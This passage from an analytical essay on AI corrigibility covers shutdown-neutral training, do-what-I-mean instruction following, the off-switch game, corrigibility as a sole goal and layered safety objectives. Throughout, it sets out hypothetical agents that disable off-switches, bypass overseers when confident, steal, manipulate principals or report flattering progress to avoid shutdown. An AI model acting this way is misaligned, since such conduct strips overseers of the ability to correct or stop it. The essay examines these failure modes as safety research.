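Random answering would have moved the average probabilities towards 0.5. Qwen's fell well below 0.5, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. Training on choices between guaranteed run lengths therefore carried over to gambles, as Thornley predicted. But the agent in the theory never pays, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still pay about three times in ten.

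The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would improve its score at every run length, although in theory it should do so in those cases. This error is in the safer direction, but it suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid options that mention shutdown, so it might not recognise resistance that takes another form. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions or small mazes, so they don't show how a POST agent would behave during a long task with real tools.

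### Fewer coins, full marks

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs and that Usefulness hides the loss. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run two. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and collects two coins. A fully neutral agent takes each run half the time and averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Yet both score full marks for Usefulness:

- Ordinary agent: 1 × 2/2 = 1
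- Neutral agent: 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1

The loss grows with the value of the longer run. If that run yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5. With two run lengths, it always collects at least half as much as the ordinary agent, but with ten it might collect little more than a tenth as much.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent can collect the most coins in such a maze only by always choosing the longer run, which is the preference they want to remove. That is a good reason to use the measure to check whether training has worked, but the measure doesn't show how much work the agent will get done.

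Thornley's better reply is that agents in the real world choose between gambles, so they would not flip a coin over how long to run. But they would still give up nothing for a longer run. How much of a drawback this is depends on who should decide when the run ends. In the dental example, the POST assistant expects 12 appointments instead of 27. The manager wants this result because she means to shut the assistant down. If she wants it to work for another week, she can leave it on. A POST agent can also take care to avoid accidents, because Thornley counts only a shutdown signal as the end of a run. A rubbish-collecting robot would wait for a gap in the traffic, since a run in which a car wrecks it can be as long as one in which it keeps working.

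Indifference to run length is a more serious problem when people would shut an agent down for behaving badly. Thornley gives the example of an agent whose goal is to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100, or steal $2, with only a 1% chance of staying on to earn the $100. Honest work has an expected value of $100, and theft has an expected value of $3. The agent still steals, because theft yields more at either run length, $2 instead of $1 if it is shut down early and $102 instead of $101 if it stays on.

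Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, but it ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection about a driver who refuses to pay a stranger $10 to protect a parked car, although paying would make a smashed windscreen much less likely. The driver would rather lose $10 than the windscreen, whereas the POST agent has no preference for the longer run. This difference clears the agent of irrationality, but it doesn't help the user, who would much rather have the $100.

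Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a drawback, but argues that people can shut the agent down and train it to count theft as bad in itself. This works for mistakes that people notice and whose harm they can tolerate. An ordinary agent might have refrained from stealing to avoid shutdown, but a POST agent has to learn separately about each kind of behaviour that its principal would punish. If it has access to a bank account or a power station, a mistake it makes before learning could do far more harm than the theft of a few coins.

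### Planning for a run that will almost certainly end

Hudson makes the related objection that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were guaranteed. Suppose the manager has ordered the dental assistant to shut down tonight, and the shutdown has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The assistant can fill 10 appointments today, or it can correct the phone numbers and fill only 8, which would raise tomorrow's total from 30 to 35 if it were still running. Because it ignores the probabilities, it scores correcting the numbers at 43 and not correcting them at 40. It therefore gives up two appointments today for a benefit it will almost certainly never get.

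The designers could make tomorrow's total count for less than 0.4 times as much as today's, and the assistant would then stop correcting the numbers. But it would also neglect that work on ordinary days, when it will almost certainly be running tomorrow. A shutdown order changes how likely the assistant is to be running tomorrow, but not how much tomorrow's total counts.

Thornley's remedy for recklessness would help here too. Training could teach the assistant to value a proper handover after a shutdown order, however long it runs. Without that training, the usual result is some wasted work, because planning for the unlikely case that it is still running tomorrow gives the assistant no reason to sacrifice anything to make that case likelier. The harm would be greater if the assistant's last actions could do lasting damage, for example by spending the clinic's savings on equipment that only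 the assistant could use.

Both objections would matter less if POST were much easier to instil than good values, since it could then serve as a backstop when other training fails. Thornley expects it to be easier, because run length is simple to observe and reward. *Towards shutdownable agents* (the June post) acknowledges that making POST robust may be just as hard, and leaves that comparison to future experiments.

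## Carrying out instructions as they were meant

Thornley offers POST as a backstop for agents whose other training has gone wrong. DWIM instead concerns what an agent works towards. How easily a principal can correct a DWIM agent depends on what the agent thinks an instruction conveys and why it follows instructions.

### A spelling corrector for Lisp

The programmer Warren Teitelman coined the term "do what I mean" (DWIM) in 1966 for software that corrected users' mistakes in the programming language Lisp, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Do What I Mean* (2012). According to Xerox PARC's *DWIM Operation*, from the manual for a version of Lisp, the computer normally reported an error when it did not recognise a name. With DWIM switched on, it first tried to correct the mistake, and the user could reject the correction by typing N. In an example from the Interlisp manual, a user types PRETTYPRNT.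 No function has that name, so DWIM searches the functions this user often calls and finds PRETTYPRINT.

Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typing errors. It often miscorrected the errors of people who typed differently, according to *DWIM*, an entry in the online computing dictionary FOLDOC. A modern AI system can fail similarly if it guesses what a typical person would mean and its principal is not typical.

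Teitelman's program also had the advantage of stepping in only when the computer could not carry out a command, so the error itself showed that something was wrong. A modern AI system can nearly always find some way to carry out an instruction in ordinary language, so it gets no such signal when it has misunderstood.

### Words, meanings and wishes

Suppose the manager of a dental practice tells its AI assistant to clear Thursday afternoon. If the assistant follows her literal words, it deletes the appointments, and patients turn up to find nobody there. If it does what she meant, it moves the patients to other days and tells them. It might also try to work out what she would want on reflection. Perhaps she needs the afternoon for accounts, hates doing accounts, and would be happier with a bookkeeper. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would leave the appointments in place and advertise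 for a bookkeeper.

Do-what-I-mean (DWIM) alignment aims at what a person meant by an instruction, which can differ from what they want. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd illustrates the difference with a good employee who is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a holiday. The employee still does not arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision.

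The line between what people mean and what they want is blurry. If the manager asks the assistant to keep Thursday free except for urgent cases, it needs some idea of what she cares about to decide whether a lost filling is urgent. Understanding everything she might mean would require understanding nearly everything she values. But the assistant can use that knowledge to interpret her instructions without acting on it when she hasn't given any instructions.

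### When to ask

Herd calls the full proposal "do what I mean and check". For example, an employee preparing a set of reports for the first time repeats back which reports the boss wants, where the figures will come from and when the reports will be ready. An AI would do the same when an instruction has conflicting readings or the stakes are high. It could learn its principal's habits over time, but Herd would relax the rule about checking consequential plans only slightly.

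Checking takes up the principal's time, so an agent needs a way to decide when it is worthwhile. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to delete the old patient list, and she could mean either of two lists. The assistant gives the likelier reading a probability of 0.9. Deleting the right list is worth 10. Asking always gets the right answer but takes up time worth 2, so it yields 8. Deleting the wrong list is worth −5 if the clinic has a backup and −200 if it does not.

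| Situation | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 8 |
| No backup | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 8 |
| No backup, and the assistant's confidence is 0.999 | 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 200 = 9.79 | 8 |

The assistant should ask whenever

(1 − p)(S + L) > c

where p is the probability that its reading is right, S the value of success, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. Without a backup, it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

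If the assistant is 0.999 confident, it goes ahead because it expects 9.79. But if its readings are right only nine times in ten, the manager still gets −11 on average. Herd's rule about high stakes helps, because the assistant would ask before any deletion it could not undo, however sure it was of her meaning. It would still fail to ask if it wrongly believed that a backup existed.

In 2024 Herd estimated, without citing a study, that language models understood what people meant over 90% of the time. Herd thought this might be adequate if the principal asked plenty of questions and the AI reviewed its major plans. Without such checks, an agent that understood exactly 90% of its instructions would get twenty in a row right only about 12% of the time, if its errors were independent. Models have improved a great deal since 2024.

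However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. If the manager misses half of the assistant's wrong readings when it asks, asking about a list with no backup yields −2.5 instead of 8. That is still better than acting at once, but it no longer protects her records.

### Why uncertainty makes an agent defer

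An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can treat an attempt to switch it off as information about those wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into the best-known argument that an AI could have its own reason to accept shutdown. The agent in the paper tries to maximise value for a person without knowing exactly what that person values. It can act without consulting the person, propose an action and wait for a response, or switch itself off.

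Suppose the dental assistant is thinking of replacing all reminder calls with text messages. It believes there is a 0.6 probability that the change is worth 10 to the manager, and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Going ahead without her has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows a good change and stops the assistant from making a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the assistant leaves its off-switch alone.

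In general, the agent's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the person, and π(U) is the probability that they let it go ahead. If the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This result depends on a link between the person's decision and what is good for them. If the manager pressed the button at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

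Real people make mistakes, but if the manager decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, still more than the 2 from going ahead. If the assistant becomes 99% sure that the change is good, however, going ahead is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9, so it bypasses her. In this example, the assistant defers only while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is. Sometimes an agent should behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off-switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

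Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want cannot choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from added uncertainty was sharper when the agent had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so an agent's confidence should match how much it knows.

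Later work narrows the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, an agent will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent can have a reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each knows things the other does not. For example, the dental assistant might know that text messages have become much cheaper and expect the manager, who has not heard, to reject the change.

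*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a finding by Milli and colleagues that when a person is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. An agent that aims to serve those preferences therefore has a reason to obey less as its understanding of the person improves.

### When the agent thinks it has learned enough

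Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised what they call the problem of fully updated deference against the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will learn from what people do, and its uncertainty will shrink. Once it trusts its own judgement more than theirs, it has no further reason to defer.

The assistant can resist shutdown well before then, while it is still very unsure what the manager wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their model can learn about the person's preferences only from the off-switch. With other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. Suppose the assistant could read the manager's old emails and then judge the text messages correctly 98% of the time. Disabling the switch and reading the emails would be worth 5.8,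 against 5 for waiting, so the assistant would resist shutdown today.

This might do little harm if the assistant came to understand her preferences correctly, but it is much more dangerous if the assistant's starting assumptions rule out her true preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI would listen to people about the colour, but nothing they did could convince it that they don't want paperclips. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives formal examples in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove an agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

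Defenders of the approach can reply that those starting assumptions are at fault, not the learning. If an agent gives some probability to what people really want and weighs the evidence properly, it will refuse shutdown only when it has good reason to think shutdown would be worse for them. More capable agents should also make fewer mistakes. This is true, but people want an off-switch largely because they may get the starting assumptions wrong. An agent with the wrong assumptions would not regard its conclusions as mistakes, however capable it was.

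A more modest reply is that uncertainty could last long enough to be useful. No agent will soon learn everything about what people want, so deference might protect people while they look for something better. People would also usually repair an AI after shutting it down, so the agent itself may value a shutdown at more than 0. Suppose the manager could have a corrected assistant running the next day, and this was worth 9. Even for an assistant that was 99% sure, waiting would then be worth 9.87, against 9.8 for going ahead. But this holds only if the assistant believes that the corrected version would serve the manager well. The paperclip AI would expect a corrected version to make fewer paperclips.

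Making the agent believe that it can never learn what people want would not help. The agent defers only if it believes that people's decisions reveal something about their preferences, and if they do, it can learn from them.

Another approach makes the agent's willingness to stop independent of its opinion about the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown order as part of what the person communicates, and requires that preferences about shutdown and about the task not affect each other, so learning more about the task could not make the agent less willing to stop. Carey similarly recommends studying systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, even if the rest of their model of human preferences is wrong.

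DWIM can provide some of this independence, because as the assistant learns more about the manager, it becomes more certain that she wants it to stop when she says "stop". If the assistant instead aims at what she would want on reflection, the problem of fully updated deference returns.

### A habit or a goal

An assistant that follows instructions out of habit interprets the current instruction, carries it out and then has no further goal. If it instead tried to maximise the number of instructions it fulfils, it would care about all the instructions it will ever receive, and so would have a reason to influence what people ask for.

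Suppose the manager gives ten instructions a week, five easy and five hard. The assistant always succeeds at the easy ones and at half of the hard ones, so it expects to fulfil 7.5. It could instead persuade her that the hard jobs are not worth doing, so that she replaces them with easy ones. If persuading her lowers the total by half an instruction, it expects to fulfil 9.5. An assistant with only the habit of carrying out instructions as they were meant never compares these totals. The maximising assistant resembles the one that cancels appointments to earn approval for filling the slots again.

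Herd describes more extreme versions, in which an AI might kill its principal after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it, or take over the world to be sure of having enough power for any future command. It might also manipulate its principal into situations that it had orders not to bring about directly. Herd thinks people could deal with these dangers by questioning the AI and giving it suitable background instructions while it is still too weak to manipulate them. This depends on AI improving slowly enough, and Herd accepts that the risks might rule the scheme out if an AI went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

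*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* favours something closer to the habit, arguing that developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways and should mostly avoid giving them long-term goals about outcomes. Small errors in such a system's motivations would matter less, because the system would not be optimising the world around them. Herd expects developers to build AI with explicit goals anyway, because agents learn and solve problems better than passive tools, and therefore wants following instructions to be the central goal. The habit is safer if it lasts, but a user can still instruct the system to pursue a long-term outcome.

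### Goals that come with an instruction

Suppose someone tells an AI with no long-term goals of its own to cure gum disease. To do what they meant, it must plan experiments, recover from failures and choose methods by their likely results over several years. The AI therefore has a consequentialist goal for as long as the project lasts. A shutdown in the second year would leave the disease uncured, so the AI has the same reason to avoid shutdown as Russell's coffee-fetching robot has.

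Developers train models to fulfil the latest instruction they have received. A capable AI that cares only about the latest instruction has a reason to stop its principal from giving another. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, May 2025) lists this difficulty first.

Herd's suggested remedy is to make the AI care more about the next instruction than the present one. A standing order could tell it to accept future commands first and pursue the current task second. But an AI that people have shut down cannot follow future commands, so this order gives it a new reason to resist shutdown. Herd therefore proposes three ranked priorities:

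1. Shut down if told to.
2. Remain open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the latest instruction.

Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, but points out that language models can already prioritise several goals fairly well. Even with this ranking, an AI can satisfy the top priority by making sure nobody tells it to shut down. Herd mentions adding careful instructions against coercing the principal, but these would also have to cover gentler methods, such as reporting good progress so that she sees no reason to intervene.

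An agent that did what its principal meant would not need the ranking. Hardly anyone who asks an AI for a cure means for it to carry on after they tell it to stop. They leave this unsaid because it is obvious, just as the manager who wants Thursday afternoon cleared does not tell the assistant not to set off the fire alarm. The conflict arises when an agent pursues the outcome an instruction asks for but drops the limits the speaker took for granted. This could easily happen over a long project. Yue's agent lost even an explicit limit when its software compressed the conversation, and training that rewards only finished work gives an AI little reason to keep unspoken ones.

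### OpenAI's rules for interpreting instructions

OpenAI tries to write many of these limits down. The *Model Spec* of October 2025 ranks instructions by where they come from. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users follow in that order, and default guidelines that the context can override come last. Web pages, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless an instruction gives them some. Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts.

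OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenage users and false premises. The notes mention no change to this ranking, though both updates also included smaller edits.

If the clinic writes the dental assistant's developer instructions and patients write to it as users, a patient cannot persuade it to ignore the clinic's rules, but the clinic can change them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, calls the ranking a deontological chain of command, meaning it is based on rules about conduct rather than results.

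OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction, but not to act on wishes that nobody has turned into a request. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the peer on its own initiative. Likewise, OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

When an instruction is unclear, the model may make a safe guess and state its assumptions. If it is acting in the world, it should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low, for the same reason as in the patient list example. It should ask before doing anything with serious consequences if the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", or if it cannot tell where an instruction came from. In an OpenAI example similar to the case of Yue's inbox, a user asks the model to unsubscribe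 from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the model offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

For longer jobs, the model and the user must agree on which subgoals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to pause. Every agreement includes a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one. Any helper the model delegates work to must keep to the same agreement and obey requests to stop. These rules would divide the search for a cure into shorter periods, each ending with a person's decision. They would also forbid the dental assistant to build a phone program that ignores the shutdown button.

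OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as ends in themselves. They may consider either only where it is "strictly instrumental" to following the chain of command. This exception looks worrying, because the coffee argument is entirely about instrumental reasons for avoiding shutdown. Other rules reduce the risk once a user orders the model to stop, because that order replaces the user's earlier request and the model no longer has an authorised task for which it needs to keep running. The exception is more troublesome before the order arrives, when a model might regard avoiding a likely interruption as part of doing the job well.

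Writing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The CoinRun agents did this when researchers moved the coin.

### Whose instructions, and what else training teaches

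By May 2025 Herd had come to think that building an AI to follow instructions was harder than it had first seemed, but also more likely to be what developers would try. Several of the difficulties Herd lists would remain even if an AI reliably did what its principal meant. The AI would still have to know who its principal is, recognise impostors, and decide what to do if the principal dies or is a group whose members disagree. More emphasis on following instructions could make an AI readier to obey anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. A faithful AI would also carry out its rightful principal's foolish or malicious instructions.

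The last difficulty Herd raises is that developers train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and the resulting aims can conflict. Herd expects this to matter more once AI systems have lasting memory, because a system that can reason about how to interpret its aims, and remember its conclusions, can in effect change what it is trying to do. A system whose only aim was to follow instructions would probably settle on that, but the result is much harder to predict when a system has several aims. Herd thinks Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal would avoid this problem, but doubts that developers will adopt it.

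A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* argues that the mixture needs more moral judgement, because training a model to refuse certain requests gives it only a reflex. The commenter says more capable AI will receive more kinds of harmful requests than any list can cover, so it will have to weigh the consequences for other people. Herd replies that developers will probably try to keep instructions dominant, because losing corrigibility would be a serious drawback, but accepts that aligning AI with human values might work.

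The two positions are easier to combine on the question of correction than this exchange suggests. An AI can decline a task as a conscientious objector, as Anthropic allows Claude to do, and still obey an order to stop.

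## Making corrigibility the AI's only goal

Herd would put shutdown at the top of a list of priorities, whereas Harms would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Such an AI could plan years ahead, behave consistently and search hard for good options, because all that effort would go into keeping its principal in control. Harms set out this proposal, called Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST), in a series of posts in 2024, beginning with *0. CAST*.

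### A tool that may be flawed

Harms's agent regards itself as a tool that may have flaws, and tries to enable its principal to find and fix them. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a discussion with the researcher Jeremy Gillen, Harms points out that accepting shutdown is only one result of this aim.

If asked for coffee, Harms's agent would confirm what kind its principal wants, check that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind, and then fetch it. It would prefer methods that people can easily see, understand and undo. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an agent that finds a refrigerator door open. The agent closes the door and tells its principal, because the principal can reopen the door if that was a mistake, but nobody can reverse the food spoiling. An agent told to throw out the food in a pantry would not be corrigible if it gave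 the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, because it would be pursuing something other than its principal's control.

It is less obvious why such an agent would do any work. The practice manager can correct her dental assistant just as easily when the appointment book is empty as when it is full. Potham and Harms answer that an order is a correction, because it addresses the agent's mistake of not yet doing what the principal wants, so an agent that ignored even one order would weaken its principal's power to correct it. On this account, the assistant fills the book because the manager asked it to.

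Making corrigibility the only goal removes the usual reason to resist correction. Under CAST, the assistant values a full book only because the manager asked for it, and pressing the button replaces that request with a new one. Potham and Harms apply the same reasoning to other convergent subgoals. The agent protects itself only to preserve a tool for its principal, helps her change its goals, and acquires resources only as she directs.

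Harms compares this with an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. However intelligent it was, it would have no reason to take over the world first. That AI would be useless, but Harms hopes a corrigible one could be as uninterested in its own survival and still do useful work. This depends on exactly what the goal is. An agent that wanted its principal to have as much power as possible over the next ten years might ignore an order to shut down tonight if it expected to protect her power better by staying on.

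Any other good behaviour has to come from instructions. The manager would tell the assistant to be honest with patients and keep their records private, and the assistant would comply because she, not the patients, is its principal. Herd's proposal to make DWIM the main goal works similarly.

Harms thinks existing training methods might produce such an agent. Developers would train a model on examples of corrigible behaviour, expose it gradually to unfamiliar situations, look for the smallest failures and retrain it on them. They would keep it off the internet and make it more intelligent only in small steps. Potham and Harms propose experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In one, the principal gives a model detailed rules for dealing with other people and then gives an order that conflicts with those rules, to see whether the model follows the newer order.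 In October 2025 Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

### A formula for the principal's power

Harms also tried to express the goal mathematically, as maximising the principal's power. Someone has power, on this account, if the world turns out better by a given set of values when they act on those values than when they act on others:

power = E[v(outcome if she acts on v)] − E[v(outcome if she acts on v′)]

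Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random from those a person might have, and E is the average over the draws. In both terms she really values v′, but in the first she acts as if she valued v.

Suppose the manager is equally likely to want Thursday afternoon free or fully booked. An outcome scores 1 if it fits v and 0 if it does not. The assistant could also wreck the clinic, which scores −10 under either set of values.

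| What the assistant does | She acts on v | She acts on v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always fills the afternoon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Obeys if her order conflicts with her real wishes, and otherwise wrecks the clinic | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The formula correctly ranks obeying her above ignoring her, but it ranks the third policy above both. In the second term she always acts on her real values, so the assistant always wrecks the clinic, and because that term is subtracted, the disaster raises the policy's score. People's orders usually reflect what they want, so this assistant would wreck the clinic nearly every time. Harms found the flaw in 2025 while working on a toy problem, and none of the researchers who had read the original work seemed to have noticed it. Harms described the full-scale version as an incentive to ruin the universe according to as many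 sets of values as possible.

Deleting the second term fixes this example, because obedience then scores 1 and the third policy −4.5. But without that term, an agent given an ambiguous order might accumulate resources until its principal clarified what she meant, because most sets of values would benefit from an AI with more resources. Harms concluded that the formula was best kept only as a cautionary example.

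The failure does not refute CAST, because developers could also train for corrigibility from examples. It does remove one of the methods Potham and Harms proposed, rewarding a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility. It also shows how easily a plausible definition of keeping someone in control can reward something terrible.

### Safety objectives ranked above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the task as a goal but ranks four safety objectives above it. Nayebi first proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across the class of worlds where the agent gets no reward once it is off, can rewrite its reward to exceed anything it could otherwise get, and gets some reward even in states that people consider catastrophic. The proof relies heavily on these assumptions,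 and the first doesn't hold for a goal that counts an ordered shutdown as a success, as Harms's does.

Nayebi's agent scores its actions on five objectives, in descending order of weight:

1. Wait for the principal's decision, instead of acting without it or shutting down unasked.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

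The agent adds up the weighted scores, but the weights are so unequal that a lower objective can never outvote a higher one. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without permission scores −1, so acting loses 2α₁, where α₁ is the weight on that objective. The most that acting could gain elsewhere is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from avoiding side effects and 2Bα₅ from the task, where B is the most the task can be worth. The agent therefore always waits if

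2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and a task worth at most 1, the left side is 20 and the right side is 19, so the guarantee holds. If the task could be worth 10, the right side would be 37 and the guarantee would fail. Designers can avoid this by capping the value of the task. The first weight only has to be large enough, whereas the reward for shutdown had to fall within a narrow range.

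This agent also avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game, because it waits no matter how sure it is or how often the manager makes mistakes.

Nayebi proves, however, that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. To prove that people will be no worse off on average, Nayebi also assumes that the principal stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than a shutdown, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average. The first assumption is hard to satisfy with an agent that asks permission for everything because, as OpenAI warned about trivial confirmations, a manager who has to approve every text message will soon approve them without reading.

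A real system would have to learn its five objectives from data, so Nayebi also bounds the probability that an imperfect agent fails to wait, lies or has a harmful side effect:

probability of failure ≤ C(ε₁ + 4ε₂)

Here ε₁ is how far the agent's planning falls short of optimal, and ε₂ is the largest error in its learned total score. C is smaller when the higher objectives outweigh the lower ones by more. In the example above, C would be 3.2 if the margin for side effects were 0.5. With that C, the agent could still fail up to 16% of the time if ε₁ and ε₂ were both 0.01. Raising the weights would widen the margins but also magnify any error in the learned safety scores.

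The bound also requires the error to be small in every situation that could arise. During training, developers can confirm that a model is accurate in the situations they thought to test, but the dangerous situations are likely to be ones they didn't think of. Nayebi acknowledges that this leaves the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases and generalising to new ones.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, but proves that no general procedure can decide whether a hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible. Auditors can check this efficiently only over a limited number of steps. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* revisits an earlier proof about agents that learn what people want from how they behave. It shows that these agents could become incorrigible if the interaction was repeated, if the person was not fully rational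 or if asking the person had a cost. In theory, Nayebi's agent can handle repeated interaction and people who are not fully rational. It would still ask if asking had a cost, but that would make it expensive to use.

Harms objects to building corrigibility out of separate requirements at all. A passage quoted in Peter McCluskey's *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) compares this to making an animal by crafting each organ separately and then joining them. Nayebi's list does leave a gap. Its third objective penalises false statements but not silence, so an assistant that noticed a serious fault in itself and said nothing would not be penalised for dishonesty. Harms's agent would have a reason to report the fault, because that helps the manager correct it. But Nayebi's requirements are precise enough for someone to find the gap.

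### Whether near misses correct themselves

The strongest reason to target corrigibility rather than human values is that developers may not have to hit the target exactly. Christiano argued that an agent that roughly serves its overseer's current preferences will also serve the overseer's preference for a more corrigible agent, and so will help to repair itself. He described the target as a broad basin, where agents that start anywhere inside tend to move towards the bottom, becoming more corrigible.

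Harms contrasts this with an AI that puts 60% of its concern into paperclips and 40% into staples. That AI has no reason to change those proportions and a good reason to stop anyone else from changing them. Suppose instead that the dental assistant accepts corrections from the manager except when it thinks she is too tired to judge. She can fix this flaw by telling it one morning, when she is rested, to accept her corrections in the evening too, because it will agree to the change.

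Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, offered a story in which this doesn't happen. An AI begins by trying to do whatever its supervisor wants. It studies psychology and realises how much she loves her best friend. Then it reads a book arguing that when she empathises with this friend, a small shadow of the friend exists in her mind. Since the AI tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. It imagines the supervisor trying to hurt her friend, is horrified, and decides to obey her in every other case. The AI is no longer corrigible, even though it expects the exception never to matter.

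Byrnes conceded that his argument rested on a made-up, humanlike story, but thought the same was true of the argument for the basin. Another researcher replied that Byrnes was describing ordinary goal drift, which could happen to any AI. An AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working for free. The researcher thought that agents get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent, and that a 95% correct version of corrigibility would help people reach 100%.

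Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but replied that the basin was supposed to solve it. An agent cannot know how a new idea will change its goals until it has the idea, and by then it may not want to change them back. It might learn to keep its goals stable only after it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

Byrnes also described an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not let Amazonian frogs go extinct. It might obey in more than 99.9% of cases and still resist any attempt to remove the exception. This example is more convincing than the story because it doesn't require speculation about how the AI came to care about frogs. The assistant that distrusted a tired manager could give up its flaw easily because it didn't value anything the flaw protected, whereas an AI that values the frogs would be giving up protection for them. So whether a nearly corrigible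 AI will correct its flaw depends on the kind of flaw, which can't be determined by counting how often the AI obeys.

Training may also produce the wrong kind of miss more often than chance would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, argues that as an agent becomes more capable in general, it learns habits that conflict with corrigibility. Harms concedes that this argument has force. An agent should learn to shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would fry its circuits, but the general lesson, to protect itself from interference, is wrong when the interference comes from its principal. Harms knew of no published experiment that measured this pressure against corrigibility, but suggested that it should be detectable even in fairly simple agents.

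In 2025 Gillen persuaded Harms that the basin metaphor obscures another problem. Two agents can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently inside. The best version of one design might be quite hard to push into misbehaving, but a more corrigible agent might require a new architecture. The developers would then have to build almost a new mind, which might not be corrigible at all.

Gillen and the researcher John Wentworth also convinced Harms that developers would soon run out of visible flaws to fix. Harms compares the developers to a mechanic whose engine makes a grinding noise. The mechanic can stop the noise without fixing the fault, but will discover the mistake by driving the car. Nobody can safely test a superhuman AI in the same way, by releasing it. Harms now expects iteration to work only if developers have a good theory of how minds work and of what will strain an agent's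 corrigibility in use.

After Harms published these doubts, one defender of CAST replied that the basin describes a real advantage, though a weaker and less reliable one than the metaphor suggests. The defender added that the shortage of visible flaws is a problem with current ways of training and checking AI, whatever goal developers choose. That is a fair point when comparing CAST with training an AI on human values, which would face the same shortage and give developers less reason to expect the AI's help. But developers would rely on that help most when they could no longer tell whether they were getting it. McCluskey, who accepts Christiano's argument, expects corrigibility to be fragile at first and less predictable the further an AI gets from the situations it was trained on.

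### One goal or several

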